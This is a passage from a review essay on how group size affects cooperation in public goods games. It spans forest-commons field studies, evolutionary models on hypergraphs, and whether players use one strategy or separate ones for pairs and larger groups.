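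Part of their explanation is that a village can't usefully hire a fraction of a guard. Suppose that a guard costs 6,000 rupees a year and that each household is willing to pay 100. A village of 30 households can raise only 3,000 rupees, but a village of 90 can raise 9,000. Only the larger village can protect its forest, although every household in both villages does the same thing. Oliver and Marwell's software package is a similar case.

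Agrawal and Goyal also argue that councils find it harder to stop people from taking more than their share as the number of users rises. No council can stop everybody, and once a village is large enough, this difficulty outweighs the advantage of having more people to pay.

Yang and colleagues criticise this work for plotting collective action against group size without allowing for other differences between the groups. A village with more households may also have a larger forest, a road or a richer council. Still, small villages could plausibly fail because a guard costs them as much as it costs a large village, which has little to do with how people respond to one another.

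### Why the field studies disagree

Some field studies find that middle-sized groups do best, but Yang and colleagues cite others that found a positive effect of group size, a negative effect, or none. Poteete and Ostrom (2004), in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, reviewed research on forests in several countries and traced much of the disagreement to three causes: researchers define their terms differently, the effect of size may not follow a straight line, and local institutions can change it.

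"Group size" has more than one meaning. Yang and colleagues counted the households in the group, and note that Olson counted everyone who could belong to it. On Wikipedia, the group could be the editors or all the readers. If 20 of a village's 200 households patrol the forest, one researcher may record a small, successful group and another a large group in which nine tenths are free riders.

Two careful studies can contradict each other if effort rises and then falls with group size. If the curve from Wolong is right, researchers who compared groups of two to eight households would conclude that larger groups work harder, and researchers who compared groups of nine to sixteen would conclude the opposite. The peak could also be at a different group size in other places. Wolong is a showcase for panda conservation, with money for payments and inspections that most forests don't have.

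Capraro and Barcelo read most of the field evidence as showing a peak at middle group sizes. They thought their laboratory peak at 15 members might help explain it, because real benefits usually stop growing at some point. This explanation fits Wolong poorly, though it may hold for a village well. The Wolong administrators gave larger parcels to larger groups to keep the area per household about the same, so a group of sixteen had roughly twice as much forest to guard as a group of eight, and the additional households still had useful work to do.

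Poteete and Ostrom also warn that group size may be as much a result of successful cooperation as a cause of it. If well-run groups attract members and badly run ones lose them, larger groups would cooperate more on average even if size itself had no effect.

People can also keep their groups from becoming too large. Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* describes a study of hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that managed forests and pastures in common. Between the 13th and 19th centuries, the region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed about the same size because those that grew too large split.

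This is evidence that the villagers found large groups hard to run, but it also makes the effect of size harder to measure. If communities split when cooperation starts to fail, the large ones that remain will be unusually good at cooperating. A researcher who compared them with small communities might find no difference, even if growth would have harmed most of the communities that split. The administrators in Wolong ruled out this kind of selection by assigning the groups themselves, though not at random.

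### The same person in several groups

Most of these studies compare different people across group sizes. Each household in the Wolong data guarded one parcel in one group, so the data can't show whether a household in a group of nine would have patrolled less in a group of three. The field studies of forests also provide little evidence about the rules households follow or what they expect of others. A household that skips its patrols may expect its neighbours to patrol or to stay at home too.

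In 2010, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld came closer to measuring people's rules by using an experiment to identify conditional cooperators among forest users in Ethiopia. They found that groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. This suggests that the rules people follow in an experiment are related to how they treat a real forest, but it does not show whether the same forest users would have followed different rules in groups of another size.

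Online records could help, because one person may contribute to several groups in the same week. Some of the editors in Taiwan probably also wrote for the English Wikipedia, which lost a much smaller share of its readers when China imposed the block. If they contributed less in Chinese but not in English, that would be good evidence that they were responding to the shrinking group rather than to a busy month or a general loss of interest in Wikipedia. Researchers would still have to ask them what they expected from the other editors.

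## Evolutionary models with one strategy for every group size

Researchers can rarely observe the same person cooperating in several groups, but modellers can put a player in any number of groups. In most of their models, the player makes the same choice in every group. This simplification makes no difference in some games, but in others it determines whether anyone cooperates.

### How a strategy spreads

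In an evolutionary model, each player uses one strategy in all of their groups and collects the payoffs. Players don't work out which strategy is best, but from time to time a player may copy someone else's, and is usually more likely to do so if that person has earned more. In biology, the same mathematics describes animals whose successful behaviour leaves them more offspring.

Llabrés and colleagues pick a player at random, then one of that player's groups, then another member of the group. The player copies this member with probability

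1/(1 + e^(−w × difference))

where the difference is how much more the other member has earned, and w sets how much earnings matter. If w is 1, a player copies somebody with equal earnings half the time, somebody 1 point ahead 73 percent of the time and somebody 3 points ahead 95 percent of the time. Players compare their totals from all their games. A strategy that loses money in some groups can therefore spread if it makes enough in others.

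In a large population where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, which modellers call well-mixed, the share of cooperators x follows the replicator equation:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors)

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everybody has the same strategy, because there is then nothing new to copy.

### Why R has to exceed the group size

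In models of the linear public goods game, each cooperator contributes 1, and the group return usually appears as a multiplication factor, R. The MPCR in a group of g members is then R/g.

In a well-mixed population, a player's g − 1 companions include (g − 1)x cooperators on average, whatever the player's own strategy. The average payoffs are

defector: R(g − 1)x/g

cooperator: R[(g − 1)x + 1]/g − 1

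and the cooperator's advantage is R/g − 1. The share of cooperators has dropped out. If R is greater than g, cooperators earn more however rare or common they are, and they spread until everyone cooperates. If R is smaller than g, they die out.

When R exceeds g, the MPCR is above 1 and there is no dilemma. So in a well-mixed population, imitation never produces lasting cooperation in a linear game that is a dilemma. Models that do produce it add something else, such as reciprocity, a network of neighbours or nonlinear benefits.

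Defection can spread slowly, though, and real interactions may end before it takes over. With the copying rule described below, a population of 1,000 that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and plays in groups of five becomes almost all defectors after about 35 rounds if the MPCR is 0.5, and after about 256 rounds if it is 0.9.

### Public goods games on hypergraphs

Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, placed this game on hypergraphs with 1,000 players. Every player is either a cooperator or a defector and uses that one strategy in groups of every size, so a cooperator pays a full token in each game, whether it has two players or five. At each step, a randomly chosen player compares their average earnings per game with those of the highest earner in one of their groups. The bigger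 the gap, the more likely the player is to copy that member.

When all groups had the same size and the hypergraph had many links, cooperation took over at about R = g, as in the derivation above. With few links, it could survive at somewhat lower R because some clusters of cooperators had little contact with defectors. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that on such sparse hypergraphs, cooperation needed a lower MPCR in larger groups. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) found that public goods games are a stronger dilemma in groups of three than in pairs. The two results need not contradict each other, because the 2026 paper measures the dilemma by the ratio of benefit to cost, which is the group return and not the MPCR.

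Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues then mixed groups of two to five members and let the factor depend on size:

R(g) = αg^β

If β is 0, the group return is the same at every size. If β is 1, the MPCR is the same at every size and equals α. If β is greater than 1, even the MPCR rises as groups grow. Writing p_g for the share of a player's games that have g members, cooperation takes over in a well-mixed population when

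α > 1/(sum of p_g × g^(β−1))

In other words, the average MPCR over all of a player's games must exceed 1. Only the average matters, because a player with one strategy can't take the gains at one group size and avoid the losses at another.

### One strategy or two in pairs and fives

Suppose Marta plays half of her games in pairs and half in groups of five, with a cost of 1 and R = 3 at both sizes. Each token she contributes returns 1.5 to her in a pair and 0.6 in a group of five. The table shows how much she gains or loses from her own contributions, compared with never contributing.

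| Strategy | Per pair | Per group of five | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.05 |
| Cooperate only in pairs | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Cooperate only in fives | 0 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| Never cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single-strategy model includes only the strategies in the top and bottom rows. Cooperators do slightly better, so everybody ends up cooperating in groups of both sizes. When strategies can depend on group size, the one in the second row does best, and everybody ends up cooperating in pairs and defecting in groups of five.

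The extra options leave the players worse off. If everybody cooperates in both pairs and groups of five, each player makes a profit of 2 per game. If they cooperate only in pairs, each makes 2 in a pair and nothing in a group of five, or 1 on average. But a player who cooperates in both could earn 0.4 more per group of five by defecting there.

The pair in this example doesn't face a social dilemma, because an MPCR of 1.5 makes cooperating profitable. The group of five does face one, and players cooperate in it only because the model makes them use the same strategy as in the pair.

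The two assumptions give different results over a wide range of R.

| R | One strategy for both sizes | A separate action at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Defect everywhere | Defect everywhere |
| 2 to 2.86 | Defect everywhere | Cooperate in pairs only |
| 2.86 to 5 | Cooperate everywhere | Cooperate in pairs only |
| Above 5 | Cooperate everywhere | Cooperate everywhere |

Using one strategy for every group size can thus suppress cooperation as well as create it. At R = 2.5, Marta gains 0.25 by contributing in a pair but loses 0.5 by contributing in a group of five. A player with one strategy for both gives up cooperating in pairs too, even though it is profitable there.

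The formula above gives the turning point as 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/5), or 2.86. *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* (Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same threshold as the average size of a group. Its players also use one strategy in all their groups. If everyone plays equally often in pairs and in groups of five, there are five pairs for every two groups of five. Those seven groups have 20 places in total, so their average size is 20/7, or 2.86.

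Below R = 2, both sizes are dilemmas and both assumptions lead to defection. The same holds for any mixture of sizes if the MPCR is below 1 in every group, because the average MPCR is then also below 1. So in a linear game and a well-mixed population, whether players have one strategy or several doesn't change the outcome as long as all their games are dilemmas.

If the multiplication factor R rises steeply with group size, contributing is profitable in groups of five but not in pairs, the reverse of the previous case. With α = 0.3 and β = 2, R is 1.2 in a pair and 7.5 in a group of five, so the MPCRs are 0.6 and 1.5. A player therefore loses 0.4 per unit contributed in a pair and gains 0.5 in a group of five. Players with one strategy again end up cooperating in both group sizes, this time because the gain in groups of five outweighs the loss in pairs.

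The most extreme case is a group of one. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) studies players who move between groups and are sometimes alone, and finds that solitary players can allow everyone to become a cooperator. A player who contributes alone gets the whole multiplied contribution back, and this gain can also offset losses in other groups.

The assumption also affects what researchers infer from real data. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues used 577,886 physics papers to estimate how the returns to teamwork depend on the number of authors. They supposed that the MPCR at each team size is proportional to the share of an author's papers with that many authors, and that authors who do their share of the work do as well on average as those who don't. The estimated MPCR peaked at three authors in *Physical Review Letters* and at five in *Physical Review Applied*.

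If authors in some field write 30 percent of their papers in pairs, 50 percent in threes and 20 percent in fours, the method gives MPCRs of 0.79, 1.32 and 0.53, which average 1 over an author's papers. Hard workers and shirkers then do equally well, as the estimate requires, but only if each author behaves the same way in every team. An author who could adjust would work hard in teams of three and shirk in the others.

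### Variation in group size

Before the hypergraph models, Peña (2011), in *Group-size diversity in public goods games*, studied what happens when group sizes vary around a given average. Players are again cooperators or defectors until they copy someone else, and they are placed in groups of random size. In the linear game, only the average size matters. Cooperation needs R above 5 whether all groups have five members or half have two and half have eight.

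The spread of group sizes also matters when the benefit isn't linear in the number of cooperators. In one of Peña's games, the first cooperator adds b to the group's benefit, the second adds w × b, the third w² × b, and so on, and the members share the total. With a cost of 1, b = 15 and w = 0.5, a population that always plays in groups of five settles at 48 percent cooperators. If half of the groups are pairs and half have eight members, it settles at 74 percent, although the average size is still five.

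This happens because small groups gain more from the change than large groups lose. A contribution returns at least 3.75 to its giver in a pair, even if the partner also contributes, while a player in a large group can lose at most 1 by contributing. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a curved function differs from the function's value at the average. Peña showed that varying the group size around a fixed average never reduces cooperation in this game, and concluded that models with one group size can underestimate cooperation.

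In this example, variation in group size raises cooperation only if players must use the same strategy in groups of both sizes. If they could act differently at each size, everyone would cooperate in pairs, but only 17 percent would in groups of eight. Since four fifths of the players are in the groups of eight, about 34 percent of all choices would be cooperative, which is less than the 48 percent when every group has five members.

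The volunteer's dilemma shows a similar gap. When the cost of volunteering is a quarter of the benefit, as before, the equilibrium rate of volunteering is 75 percent in pairs and 18 percent in groups of eight. If each person has to use the same strategy in both sizes, and there are as many pairs as groups of eight, the population settles at 26 percent, which is well below the equilibrium for pairs and above the one for groups of eight. Peña found that variation in group size increases volunteering when the cost is low and reduces it when the cost is high. For an average size of five, the effect reverses at a cost of about a fifth of the benefit.

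*Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2016) traced part of this pattern to the difference between the average group size and the average player's group size. When half of the groups have two members and half have eight, the average group has five members, but the average player is in a group of 6.8, because more people are in the groups of eight. More variation in group size therefore also puts the average player in a larger group, where volunteering is less worthwhile. If the average player's group size stays fixed, more variation around it always favours volunteering. These players, too, have one of two strategies and use it at every group size.

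### When the benefit curves in opposite directions

Players in the model by Llabrés and colleagues also use one strategy for every group size, but the benefit can grow differently with the number of cooperators in pairs and in groups of three. In a pair, for example, the second cooperator may add less than the first, as when one person could do most of the cleaning alone. In a group of three, each additional cooperator may add more than the one before, as when a heavy table takes several people to move.

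Suppose cooperating costs 1 and the first cooperator adds 2.2 to the group's benefit. In a pair, the second cooperator adds half as much as the first. In a group of three, each cooperator adds twice as much as the one before. The table shows what a player gains or loses by cooperating.

| Others who cooperate | In a pair | In a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| One | −0.45 | +0.47 |
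| Two | – | +1.93 |

In pairs, individuals do better by cooperating when few others do, so cooperators and defectors coexist. In groups of three, they do better by doing what the others do, so either everybody ends up cooperating or everybody ends up defecting, depending on how many cooperated at the start.

If four fifths of the games are played in pairs, a population whose members use one strategy for every group size settles at 24 percent cooperators when it starts with fewer than 76 percent, and reaches full cooperation when it starts with more. Llabrés and colleagues show that a mixture of cooperators and defectors and full cooperation can't both be stable when all groups have the same size, or when the benefit curves the same way at both sizes.

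Full cooperation at both sizes also couldn't occur if players chose separately for each size. About 18 percent would then cooperate in pairs, however many did so at first, and everybody would cooperate in groups of three if more than 17 percent did so at first. When players use a single strategy and all cooperate, each loses 0.45 in every pair but gains 1.93 in every group of three. With four pairs for each group of three, the gains exceed the losses by 0.13, so players keep cooperating.

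The new behaviour comes from averaging the payoff differences at the two sizes before selection acts on them. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) averages these differences in the same way for a different set of two- and three-player games. The result of Llabrés and colleagues requires both mixed group sizes and a single strategy per player for both sizes.

### Populations with lasting neighbours

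The rule that one strategy and several give the same result when every game is a dilemma holds for well-mixed populations. It may fail if players keep meeting the same neighbours. Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, derived a condition for hypergraphs in which every player belongs to d groups of g members. When earnings have only a weak influence on whom people copy, selection favours cooperation if

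R > dg/(d + 1)

This threshold is less than g because a cooperator in such a population has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has. With four groups per player, R must exceed 1.6 in pairs and 4 in groups of five. At R = 1.9, contributing lowers a player's own payoff at both sizes, yet selection would favour cooperation in a population of pairs and defection in a population of fives. Players who belong to both kinds of group but have only one strategy must cooperate in both or defect in both, so assuming a single strategy could affect the outcome here even though every game is a dilemma.

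The advantage depends on how players copy each other. In Guo and colleagues' model, a player chooses whom to copy from among all neighbours, favouring the successful ones. In Llabrés and colleagues' model, a player compares earnings with one randomly chosen neighbour. On hypergraphs where everyone belongs to the same number of groups, Llabrés and colleagues found almost no difference from a well-mixed population.

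Players in these models use the same strategy in all their groups, large and small, so those who belong to more groups also have more influence. Burgio and colleagues built populations of 500 in which a few well-connected players, or hubs, belong to many groups. Cooperation survived at 78 percent of the threshold for a well-mixed population when all games were pairs, and at 60 percent when groups of three replaced the triangles of pairs. Llabrés and colleagues also found that hubs help cooperation, especially if the first cooperators are hubs. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they divided each player's earnings by the number of games, while the other two teams added the earnings up, so that cooperating hubs earned a lot and others copied them.

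In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) let players copy a random member of a successful group instead of a successful individual. In five networks of political collaboration, cooperation then needed a factor of about a tenth of the average group size, compared with 1.2 times the average when players copied successful individuals. Successful groups tend to contain cooperators, even though defectors do better within each group. In this model, a player who copies a cooperator from one successful group also cooperates in all their other groups.

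### Why modellers keep the assumption

Modellers use one strategy for every group size partly because it is simpler. The share of cooperators is then enough to describe a well-mixed population. If players could choose separately whether to cooperate in groups of two, three, four and five, there would be 16 possible strategies, and with ten different sizes there would be 1,024. Holding everything else fixed also helps modellers isolate the effect of a network or of varied group sizes. Peña chose simple assumptions for this purpose, and Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues offer their game as a baseline that others can add to.

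The assumption of one strategy for every group size may be realistic for some organisms. Peña's examples of public goods include enzymes that microorganisms produce. If a microbe can't detect how many others share its enzyme, it can't adjust to their number, so its one strategy has to do well on average over groups of all sizes. The same is true of people who don't know how large their group is, such as contributors to an anonymous online project.

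People can usually tell a pair from a crowd. For them, assuming one strategy for every group size is safest when the population is well-mixed and cooperating raises a player's own payoff at every group size or at none, as in a linear game with a constant MPCR. The assumption is riskiest when cooperating raises that payoff at some sizes but not at others, because players in the model then have to accept losses they could avoid by responding to group size. A modeller can check this before running the model by calculating the gain from cooperating at each size. Sadekar and colleagues study what players would do if they could act differently in groups of different sizes. They allow only pairs and groups of three, which keeps the number of strategies to four.

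## Models with a separate strategy for each group size

In the model of Sadekar and colleagues, each player has one action for pairs and one for groups of three. A player can cooperate at both sizes, at neither, or at only one. Players have no contribution schedule and no expectations about others, so this is about the simplest size-dependent strategy possible.

The model developed from one in which players had a single action for both group sizes. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2024) found in *Explosive Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Higher-Order Networks* that cooperation in this earlier model could appear abruptly once triples made up enough of the games, provided enough players cooperated at the start.

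### The payoffs in pairs and triples

Pairs play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In triples, a player gets one of the same four payoffs if the other two members act alike, and one of two new payoffs, G or W, if they don't.

| Game | What the others do | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Partner cooperates | R | T |
| Pair | Partner defects | S | P |
| Triple | Both cooperate | R | T |
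| Triple | One cooperates, one defects | G | W |
| Triple | Both defect | S | P |

T is larger than R, and P is larger than S, so defecting always pays in a pair. It also pays in a triple if the other two both cooperate or both defect. What happens in the remaining case depends on

α = W − G

which is the amount a player gains by defecting when exactly one of the other two cooperates. (It has nothing to do with the α in the formula of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues.)

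If α is above zero, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so the triple is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense. Sadekar and colleagues found that only 10 to 20 percent of players generally cooperate in that case. If α is below zero, Marta does better by cooperating when exactly one other member does. The triple then has a cooperation problem that isn't a social dilemma, like the garden gate that takes two people to lift.

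In most of the experiments described so far, α is positive. In a linear public goods game with three members, α is 1 − MPCR for each token, which is positive whenever the game is a dilemma. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma and the volunteer's dilemma, α equals the cost of cooperating. The model therefore produces the most cooperation in a kind of game for which there is little evidence from real people.

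### Why a negative α can sustain cooperation

A calculation for a large, well-mixed population shows the effect of α. If R is 1, P is 0, T is 1.2, S is −0.2, G is 0.7 and W is 0.2, then α is −0.5. In a pair, Marta always gets 0.2 less by cooperating than by defecting. In a triple, she gets 0.2 less by cooperating if the other two act alike, but 0.5 more if one of them cooperates and the other defects.

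If a share x of players cooperate in triples, the chance that exactly one of Marta's two companions cooperates is 2x(1 − x). On average, cooperating in a triple therefore gains her

−0.2 + 1.4x(1 − x)

This is positive when x is between 17 and 83 percent. If more than 17 percent cooperate in triples at the start, the population settles at 83 percent. If fewer do, cooperation dies out because cooperators meet each other too rarely. In pairs, cooperation dies out regardless of how many cooperate at the start.

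If each player must instead use the same action at both sizes, and plays equally often in each, everybody ends up defecting. The average gain from cooperating in a triple is never more than 0.15, which doesn't make up for the loss of 0.2 in each pair. With separate actions, cooperation survives in triples because players can cooperate there without taking the loss in pairs.

With a lower α, the comparison comes out the other way. If G is 1 and W is 0, α is −1.

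| α | Strategy | Cooperate in pairs | Cooperate in triples | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | One action for both sizes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.5 | A separate action for each | 0% | 83% | 41% |
| −1 | One action for both sizes | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| −1 | A separate action for each | 0% | 91% | 45% |

The table assumes that half of the players cooperate at the start. When α is −1, the gains in triples outweigh the losses in pairs, but players who can tell the sizes apart avoid those losses. As in the linear game, size-dependent strategies can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on the payoffs.

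When α is above zero, the calculation predicts no lasting cooperation, but Sadekar and colleagues still found some in their simulations. Their players are on a network and keep meeting the same neighbours, which may protect a few cooperators, as it does in some of the single-strategy models.

### Copying an action from the other size

Players in the model imitate their neighbours, and are more likely to copy one who has earned more. A player updating her action for pairs usually copies the neighbour's action for pairs, but with probability p_switch she copies the neighbour's action for triples instead. Suppose that p_switch is 0.2 and that Marta updates her action for pairs by copying Ana, who defects in pairs and cooperates in triples. Marta then has an 80 percent chance of adopting defection in pairs and a 20 percent chance of adopting cooperation.

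When p_switch is zero, nobody copies an action from one group size to the other. When it is 0.5, the copied action is equally likely to come from either size. Even then the model differs from a single-strategy model, because Marta can copy cooperation for her pairs and defection for her triples.

This kind of copying can spread cooperation into games where defection earns more. It can also spread defection from the pairs to the triples. To compare the two effects, we can use the payoffs with α at −0.5 again and assume that a fixed share of players in each round copy a random person's action from the other group size, regardless of what that person has earned. Otherwise, the population follows the replicator equation. If half of the players initially cooperate at each size, the population settles as follows.

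| Share copying across sizes each round | Cooperate in pairs | Cooperate in triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 1% | 4% | 78% |
| 5% | 15% | 66% |
| 10% | 22% | 57% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

A little copying between group sizes sustains some cooperation in pairs but reduces it in triples. Too much copying recreates the problem of having a single strategy, and cooperation collapses at both sizes. The share in the table is not the same as p_switch, because in the full model the chance of copying also depends on earnings, and the network has an effect too.

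### Pairs inside triples

The network determines how much Marta's pairs overlap with her triples. She might share a flat with Ana and also run a stall with Ana and Ben, so the pair is nested in the triple. Or she might run the stall with two people she never meets otherwise. Sadekar and colleagues varied this overlap as well as p_switch. They found that nested groups play a crucial role, and that links between the two group sizes can raise cooperation above the level reached in models with one strategy per player.

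A likely reason is that overlap brings together people who learned to cooperate from the same source. Suppose that Marta, Ana and Ben cooperate in their triple and, by copying each other across sizes, start to cooperate in pairs too. If they also play in pairs with one another, each earns 1 per pair. If their partners in pairs are strangers, only one in ten of whom cooperates, each earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08 per pair on average, compared with 0.12 for defecting. So in the overlapping network, a neighbour who compares earnings sees cooperators doing well in pairs and may copy them.

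This requires both kinds of link. Copying across sizes lets cooperation spread directly from the triple to the pairs, but without overlap, the new cooperators in the pairs mostly meet defectors.

Overlap is common in ordinary life, as when colleagues work in pairs on some days and in a team on others, but it is unusual in experiments. Researchers who test people at several sizes normally put them into new groups each time so that what happened in one group doesn't affect the next. This helps isolate the effect of size, but it removes the conditions under which the model predicts the most interesting results.

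### The evidence cited for separate actions

Sadekar and colleagues cite five works for their claim that people behave differently in groups of different sizes. Four are about animal behaviour, and none of those measured whether people cooperate differently in small and large groups. The fifth, a 2024 paper by Quan and colleagues, appeared in a physics journal.

One is a review, *Social network theory in the behavioural sciences*, in which Krause, Croft and James (2007) argue that network theory had taught researchers much about human society but was still little used to study animals. They also identify questions about animals that it could help answer. The review is reasonable to cite for the value of network theory, but it doesn't test anyone's strategy.

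Funato and colleagues (2011) come closest in wording in *A model for group size dependent behaviour*, which describes a "group-size-dependent strategy in crickets". They watched four male crickets fight in each of three arena sizes, so the experiment varied crowding but not group size.

In the smallest arena, even the top-ranked cricket soon became much less aggressive. In the medium one, one cricket dominated the other three throughout. In the largest, one or two crickets stayed aggressive. The top-ranked crickets' average score on a dominance index, which is close to 1 for a cricket that nearly always wins, was 0.31 in the smallest arena, 0.94 in the medium one and 0.87 in the largest.

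Funato and colleagues then looked for a mechanism that could produce this pattern. They built a robot that fights on contact. Fighting builds up a charge, and the robot switches to avoidance once the charge passes a threshold. In computer simulations of these robots, they added a memory of defeat, which made the charge build up faster and drain more slowly after a loss. Groups with this memory changed with arena size much as the crickets had, though in the largest arena all four simulated robots stayed aggressive. Groups without the memory didn't separate into lasting winners and losers.

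Every robot followed the same rule in every arena, without any information about the size of the arena or the number of other robots in it. Crowding changed how often the robots met, and therefore how many defeats they remembered. So the paper is evidence that behaviour can depend on a group's circumstances without a separate strategy for each set of circumstances. It would better support a model with one rule and changing experience than a model with two independent actions.

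The same difficulty arises in *A primer on the relationship between group size and group performance* (Cantor, Aplin and Farine, 2020), which shows that groups of different sizes perform differently at solving new problems even when nothing else differs between them. Suppose that each bird in a flock has a 10 percent chance of working out how to open a feeder. The chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent in a pair and 65 percent in a flock of ten, although no bird behaves differently in the larger flock. The paper's simulations are meant to give researchers a baseline, so that they don't mistake this effect of numbers for a change in how the animals behave.

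Ogino, Maldonado-Chaparro and colleagues (2023) did observe individual behaviour, in *Group-level differences in social network structure remain repeatable after accounting for environmental drivers*. They photographed 12 captive colonies of zebra finches every three seconds and recorded which birds perched in contact and which fed together. Their main question was whether colonies kept a characteristic social structure after accounting for weather, space and other conditions, and in many respects they did.

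Group size was one of those other conditions. In larger colonies, birds seemed choosier about whom they perched against but less choosy about whom they fed with. So what individuals did was linked to group size, but the sizes varied little. Each colony began with 28 birds and none fell below 22, and the numbers changed only because birds died or went to the vet. We can learn very little from differences between finch colonies of 24 and 28 about whether a person who cooperates with one partner will cooperate with two.

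Better support was available from economics and psychology. For example, Buso and colleagues found that students cooperated less in groups of three than in pairs, the two group sizes in the model. Their result supports the claim that average behaviour changes with group size, but it doesn't show that a person's actions in the two sizes are independent.

### How closely a person's actions are related

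Data from people who chose at several group sizes allow a rough test of whether their choices at different sizes were independent. In Pereda and colleagues' experiment, 27 of the 107 volunteers cooperated in groups of 5 and 37 cooperated in groups of 40. If each person's two choices were unrelated, about 9 people would have cooperated in both and about 62 would have made the same choice twice. The actual numbers were 20 and 83.

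Of those who cooperated in groups of 5, 74 percent also cooperated in groups of 40, compared with 21 percent of those who had defected in groups of 5. Knowing what someone does at one group size therefore helps considerably in predicting what they do at another. Some of this consistency may come from people wanting to look consistent, but they made the two choices 14 weeks apart.

A person's schedules for different group sizes are even more closely related. In Li and Noussair's experiment, 44 of the 66 students had the same type in pairs, fours and eights. Given how common each type was at each size, only about 8 would have done so if the three schedules were unrelated.

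A single-strategy model leaves out people who act differently in groups of different sizes, and a model with independent actions doesn't explain why most people act similarly from one size to the next. Copying across sizes doesn't fully explain this either. If Marta copies in her pairs what Ana does in her triples, the population's rates of cooperation in pairs and triples tend to become more alike, but Marta's own two actions aren't directly linked. On an overlapping network, some link will arise anyway because Marta and her neighbours copy each other back and forth. But people in Pereda's experiment were consistent even though they couldn't copy anyone.

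A modeller could represent this more directly by adding a probability that a player uses the same action in pairs and triples. With that probability, Marta would repeat her action for pairs in a triple, and otherwise she would use a separate one. A probability of 1 gives the single-strategy model and 0 gives two separate actions, so data from within-subject experiments could be used to choose a value in between. Alternatively, players could differ in a general tendency to cooperate, which then rises or falls with group size.

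Models in which players can only cooperate or defect also can't represent small adjustments like those Goeree and colleagues saw. Somebody who gives 12 tokens in a pair and 10 in a group of four must count either as unchanged or as having switched from cooperation to defection.

### One rule with different information

The strategy-method experiments suggest another kind of model, in which players use the same rule in groups of different sizes, but group size affects what they know or expect. Several models are similar, though they weren't designed to compare pairs with larger groups as Sadekar and colleagues do.

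In Wang (2023), players follow fixed social norms and respond to the reputation of the group as a whole. The norms, known as the leading eight, are rules for judging others as good or bad and for acting on that judgement. Earlier theorists had found that these norms could sustain cooperation between two people. In a public goods game, players also need a criterion for when a group counts as good. Wang found that changing this criterion can undermine the norms, but that all eight can sustain cooperation over a range of criteria, with a moderate one working best.

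The model suggests how group size could affect players who never change their rule. Suppose Marta cooperates whenever she judges her group to be good, and 80 percent of people have a good reputation.

| Marta's criterion | Chance she cooperates with 1 other member | Chance she cooperates with 10 others |
|---|---|---|
| All the others must be good | 80% | 11% |
| More than half of the others must be good | 80% | 97% |

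She cooperates much less in the larger group if her criterion is strict, and more if it is lenient. An observer who recorded only her actions could easily conclude that she used different strategies for pairs and larger groups.

The model that Zajkowski and colleagues fitted to their participants' choices is another example, but it uses fading memory instead of reputation. RIKEN's *How group size affects cooperation* (2025), a press release from the Japanese research institute, mentions plans to explore the findings in schools and companies. These settings would be a useful test because people there can often remind themselves who did what.

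Expectations can also come from experience within the group. Suppose that four in five people are conditional cooperators, who give all 20 of their tokens in the first round and then match the average of what the others gave in the previous round. The rest are free riders, who give nothing. In 64 percent of pairs, both people are conditional cooperators and keep giving 20. Only 17 percent of groups of eight have no free rider. In a group of eight with one free rider, the other seven each give about 17 tokens in the second round, 15 in the third and 5 by the tenth.

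In this example, everybody starts with the same expectation and follows the same rule at both group sizes, yet cooperation lasts much better in pairs. Nosenzo and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in Nottingham at the higher return, but at the lower return the larger groups cooperated more from the first round. To produce that early lead, players would need to start with different expectations at different group sizes, or follow a rule that takes account of the total benefit to the group.

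A difference between group sizes could last indefinitely if people learn a separate action for each size, but it should shrink as they learn if it comes only from their starting expectations. Suppose everyone gives 80 percent of what they expect the others to give on average, and at first expects 5 tokens in a pair and 10 in a group of eight. They give 4 and 8 tokens in the first round. If they then expect what they saw in the previous round, they give about 0.5 and 1.1 tokens by the tenth, and the effect of group size has almost disappeared.

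The models also give different predictions for how a player responds to reliable information about what others did. If Marta defects in her garden club because she expects the others to stay at home, learning that thirty of them turned up last week should bring her out to weed. A player with a fixed action for large groups would ignore this information and start to cooperate only after copying someone else.
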